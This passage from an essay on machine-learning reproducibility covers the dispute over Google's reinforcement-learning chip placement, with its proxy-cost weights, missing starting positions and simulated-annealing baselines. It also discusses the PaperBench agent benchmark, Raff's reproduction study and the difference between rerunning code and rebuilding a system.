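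Google had also released two parts of the program only in compiled form, which a computer can run but people can't easily read. One places the standard cells and the other calculates the proxy cost. Cheng and colleagues worked out what both did and published their own versions. They found, for example, that the density term averages only the most crowded 10% of grid cells.

Which of two layouts is better can depend on the weights. The table uses figures that Cheng and colleagues later published for BlackParrot, an open-source processor design, and adds the cost computed with the paper's weights.

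| Layout | Wirelength | Density | Congestion | Cost with both weights at 0.5 | Cost with both weights at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's system, pre-trained | 0.066 | 0.755 | 1.053 | **0.970** | 0.084 |
| Human expert | 0.054 | 1.158 | 1.260 | 1.263 | **0.078** |

Google's system has the better layout with weights of 0.5, but the human layout is better with weights of 0.01 because wirelength then dominates the cost. After full wiring, the human layout used 22% less wire and had a much smaller total delay. Google's system would have produced a different layout if it had trained with the smaller weights, so the table doesn't show which weights are better for training.

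Google seems to have changed the weights between the paper and the code, so the 0.01 was probably not a misprint. Mirhoseini and colleagues plotted the cost of layouts during training on Ariane, another open-source processor, on an axis that ends at 0.4. The layouts that Google's system later produced for Ariane with weights of 0.5 had costs between 0.8 and 1.0.

### Starting positions and baselines

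The undocumented starting positions drew the most attention. Before the network places anything, the program clusters the standard cells using positions that commercial software has already assigned. When Cheng and colleagues supplied poor positions instead, the final wires were up to 10% longer. This suggested that part of the result credited to reinforcement learning came from the commercial software.

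Cheng and colleagues also strengthened a baseline that Mirhoseini and colleagues had used, simulated annealing. This method from the 1980s makes random changes to a layout and accepts some that make it worse, but fewer as the run goes on. Cheng and colleagues allowed it more kinds of change and better starting layouts, following an unpublished manuscript from inside Google. It then reached a lower proxy cost than Google's system on four of six modern test designs and on all 17 older ones. Google's system trains to minimise this cost, so the result challenges the learning method itself. Human experts also did better than Google's system on the large designs.

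### Google's reply

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, replied that Cheng and colleagues had not run the published method. Their main objections were these:

- **No pre-training.** The system had to learn each test design from scratch. On Ariane, Google had found that a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one reached in six.
- **Less compute.** Cheng and colleagues used 26 programs to collect training experience instead of 512, and eight GPUs instead of 16.
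- **Incomplete training.** On all four designs with published training curves, the runs stopped before the loss had settled.
- **Old test designs.** Cheng and colleagues used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, while Google's chips used processes below 7 nanometres, where wiring becomes congested sooner.

Goldie and colleagues overstated their case when they compared the missing pre-training to testing a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go, because their critics did train the network on each design. AlphaGo Zero also started without having seen a game, but it then played millions, so it is fair to ask how long the critics trained the network.

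Goldie and colleagues explained that Cheng's team had started all the components at a single point, which ruined the clusters. When Goldie's team tested one TPU block without starting positions, wirelength was 0.8% shorter and total delay about 5% larger, which they counted as no loss of quality.

They also objected to the comparison with commercial software, which was closed-source and newer than their method. They wrote that in a blind test in May 2020, Google's system beat one leading commercial tool on 13 of 20 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against another, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. Licence terms forbid naming the tools or publishing the details, so outsiders can't check these results.

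The two sides also disagree about what Google's engineers approved. Cheng and colleagues thanked the engineers for months of guidance. Goldie and colleagues replied that the engineers had confirmed only that a beginner's example ran, and had warned Cheng's group about the small amount of compute and the untuned weights. The paper's lead authors had not been consulted. Informal answers helped the people who rebuilt AlphaZero, but here they led to another dispute.

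### The critics run it again

Google released a pre-trained network in August 2024, which allowed a better test. Cheng and colleagues then published an updated assessment, which a journal accepted in December 2025. They trained the system from scratch, continued training from Google's network and, for the Ariane design, also pre-trained their own network. They doubled the training length, raised the number of experience collectors to 256 and added 7-nanometre designs, including the only test design that Google has made public.

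On that design, their runs of Google's system reached a lower proxy cost than the reference result Google had published with its code. This is good evidence that they were running the system properly, and nobody rebuilding AlphaZero could make the same check. Simulated annealing still did better, with less compute.

Across the nine main combinations of design and manufacturing process, the comparison between simulated annealing and Google's pre-trained system was mixed:

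| Measure | Simulated annealing better | Google's pre-trained system better |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy cost | 6 | 3 |
| Wirelength after full wiring | 7 | 2 |
| Total delay | 3 | 6 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that simulated annealing remains superior. The first two measures support this, but the third does not. Their case is stronger on computing time. On one design, simulated annealing used about 900 CPU-hours and Google's system used about 21,500, counting one GPU as ten CPUs. Human experts did better than Google's system in five of six cases on the large designs.

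The objection about compute is now much weaker. Mirhoseini and colleagues used at most 96 GPU-hours on each block, running 16 GPUs for up to six hours. In the new tests on 45-nanometre designs, the critics used about 290 to 730 GPU-hours, running eight GPUs of the same generation for 36 to 92 hours. They still ran half as many collectors as Google, so their claim that no gap remains is slightly overstated.

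Pre-training mattered in some cases. On Ariane, training from scratch took about as long as starting from a pre-trained network, contrary to Google's earlier findings. On a design with four copies of Ariane, training from scratch failed three times, while pre-trained networks learned. So Goldie and colleagues were right that leaving out pre-training could change the result, though including it did not change the overall ranking.

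Cheng and colleagues also repeated the starting-position test with the newer code, and the 10% effect no longer appeared. They note that the earlier test used an older version and half as much training. The starting positions were a real missing detail, but they did not explain the system's performance in general.

### How *Nature* handled the dispute

According to Goldie and colleagues, *Nature* added an editor's note in September 2023 and began a second peer review. In April 2024 an editor told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". The journal published an addendum and removed the note in September 2024.

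Two months later, Igor Markov argued in a meta-analysis, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, that the paper had withheld critical steps and most of the inputs others needed to reproduce the results. Goldie and colleagues answered that Markov had co-written one of the two evaluations in the meta-analysis without disclosing it, and held a senior position at Synopsys, which sells competing software. Google's researchers also have an interest in the outcome, as does Kahng, who helped create RePlAce.

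Google reports that it used the system's layouts for 10, 15 and then 25 blocks in three generations of its TPUs. This shows that the system is useful to Google, but not that it beats a well-tuned alternative on the same blocks. Cheng and colleagues write that no outside group had published a successful reproduction as of November 2025. Goldie and colleagues point to a replication by another team at Google, which had access to data that outsiders lack.

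The next table separates the disagreements that come from missing information from those that do not.

| Disagreement | Did the 2021 paper leave something out? | State of the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | Yes, the paper does not mention them | Little effect in the newer version |
| Weights in the proxy cost | No, but the released code uses different ones | Critics follow the engineers' advice |
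| Calculation of the proxy cost | Yes, many steps | Critics worked them out, then used Google's compiled program |
| Pre-training | No, it is central to the paper | Critics added it, with a similar ranking |
| Compute and training length | Mostly no | Critics now use more GPU-hours but fewer collectors |
| Strength of the baselines | No, this is a choice of comparison | Still open |
| Results on Google's own blocks | Yes, most of the data | Outsiders cannot check them |

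Supplying details afterwards settled the first disagreement and narrowed several others. It could not settle which baseline is fair, and nobody can repeat the main comparison without Google's private chip designs. Goldie and colleagues report asking more than ten times for the design files behind the critics' 2023 results without receiving them, but Cheng and colleagues have published their code, scripts and data for the updated assessment.

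### Replication by AI agents

AI agents that write and run code have made it easier to attempt many replications. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether an agent can replicate 20 machine-learning papers that a leading conference highlighted in 2024. The agent must write the code from scratch, without using the authors' own.

The original authors helped OpenAI write a grading rubric for each paper. Each rubric divides the replication into small requirements, for example that the code implements a certain step, that it runs, or that its results agree with the paper. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, an average of about 416 per paper. Reviewers had rated these papers among the year's best, but the authors still had to clarify points they had left unclear. The agents received these clarifications with the papers.

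Every agent received the clarifications, so the scores don't show how much they helped. A direct test would give agents the same papers with and without the clarifications. It would also show which omissions matter, because the rubric records the steps at which an agent fails.

In the original tests, the best agent earned an average of 21% of the available credit. On a subset of three papers, researchers who had or were pursuing machine-learning doctorates reached 41% after 48 hours, against 27% for OpenAI's o1 model. The human score shows how much work readers must still do to reproduce a paper, even with the authors' clarifications. The agents' scores date from spring 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now, because agents have since become much better at long programming tasks.

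### Which papers can others reproduce?

The most direct evidence on whether authors' answers help comes from Edward Raff, a machine-learning researcher who tried to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Raff reports succeeding with 162 (63.5%). Raff avoided looking at the authors' code, so the study measures whether the paper alone was enough.

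Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers and reproduced 85% of the papers when they replied, but only 4% when they did not. Some of this difference probably comes from the kind of author who replies, since people who answer questions may also write clearer papers, keep better records or have more confidence in their results. The figures also depend on the skills of one researcher, who made all the attempts.

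Raff could reproduce papers more often when they stated their hyperparameters, which fits the experience of people who rebuilt AlphaZero. Whether the authors had released code made no significant difference. Raff never used that code, so the result does not show that code is useless, only that authors who release it do not necessarily write papers that can be reproduced without it.

Conferences have responded with checklists. Since 2019 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has asked authors how they chose their hyperparameters, how many runs they made and what hardware they used. The share of accepted papers with code rose from about half in 2018 to about three quarters in 2019, but the conference also began encouraging authors to submit code that year, so the checklist's own effect is unknown. A checklist could also lead more authors to share code without making their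 results easier to reproduce.

A checklist question about hyperparameters would have revealed AlphaGo Zero's missing exploration constant, but probably not that AlphaZero's search scored results from 0 to 1 or that Google's program needed starting positions. The authors may not have thought of the last two as choices.

### What disclosure costs the authors

Releasing Google's chip-placement code took more than a year. According to Goldie and colleagues, a separate team reproduced the results with the original program, wrote its own version, reproduced the results again with that version and released it. Google also had to remove links to its internal systems and comply with export controls. The public program is therefore a rewrite, which may explain some of the differences that Cheng and colleagues found between the paper and the code.

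Tanksley and Wunsch stress the commercial reasons for withholding details. They note that Google's market value rose by more than $350 billion in the three years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They attribute only part of this rise to the match, but think the company's reputation in the field was valuable enough to justify the secrecy. They also estimate that releasing the code and trained networks would have cut the cost of replication by several orders of magnitude. Secrecy therefore protected DeepMind's advantage but left others to pay much more to rebuild its systems.

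Authors don't control everything that others need to reproduce their work. Makers of chip-design software had long restricted what researchers could publish about their tools. Cheng and colleagues could share the scripts that run the software after two of these companies, Cadence and Synopsys, changed their policies. For designs in a commercial 12-nanometre process, they still had to publish relative figures to protect the manufacturer's data.

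### Rerun the code or rebuild the system?

If authors release everything, others can rerun their work, but researchers disagree about how much that proves. *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (Gundersen, 2020) surveys the definitions and quotes the computer scientist Chris Drummond: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them." By this definition, a rerun only replicates a result and an independent rebuild reproduces it, which fits Tanksley and Wunsch's preference for rebuilding.

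Gundersen prefers to call the evidence from such changed experiments corroboration, because one can reproduce an experiment but can only support a theory with new tests. In these terms, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo corroborated the theory that a program can master Go through self-play and search, but they did not reproduce DeepMind's experiment, since nobody could compare the outcomes directly.

Goldie and colleagues, by contrast, criticise Cheng and colleagues for reimplementing parts of the system, which could have introduced errors, and recommend using the released code. This is good advice for judging a method that seems to fail, because failed rebuilds are so hard to interpret. Cheng and colleagues accepted this in practice in their updated assessment, where they used Google's own program to calculate the proxy cost and checked their training against Google's reference result.

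But the critics found the starting positions and the changed weights only because they compared the paper's description with the program in order to rebuild it.

Cheng and colleagues packaged their simulated annealing program so that it gives identical results on different computers, and several outside researchers have repeated those runs. Rerunning it takes less than 12 hours on one server, a tiny fraction of the computing that any full-scale rebuild of AlphaZero used.
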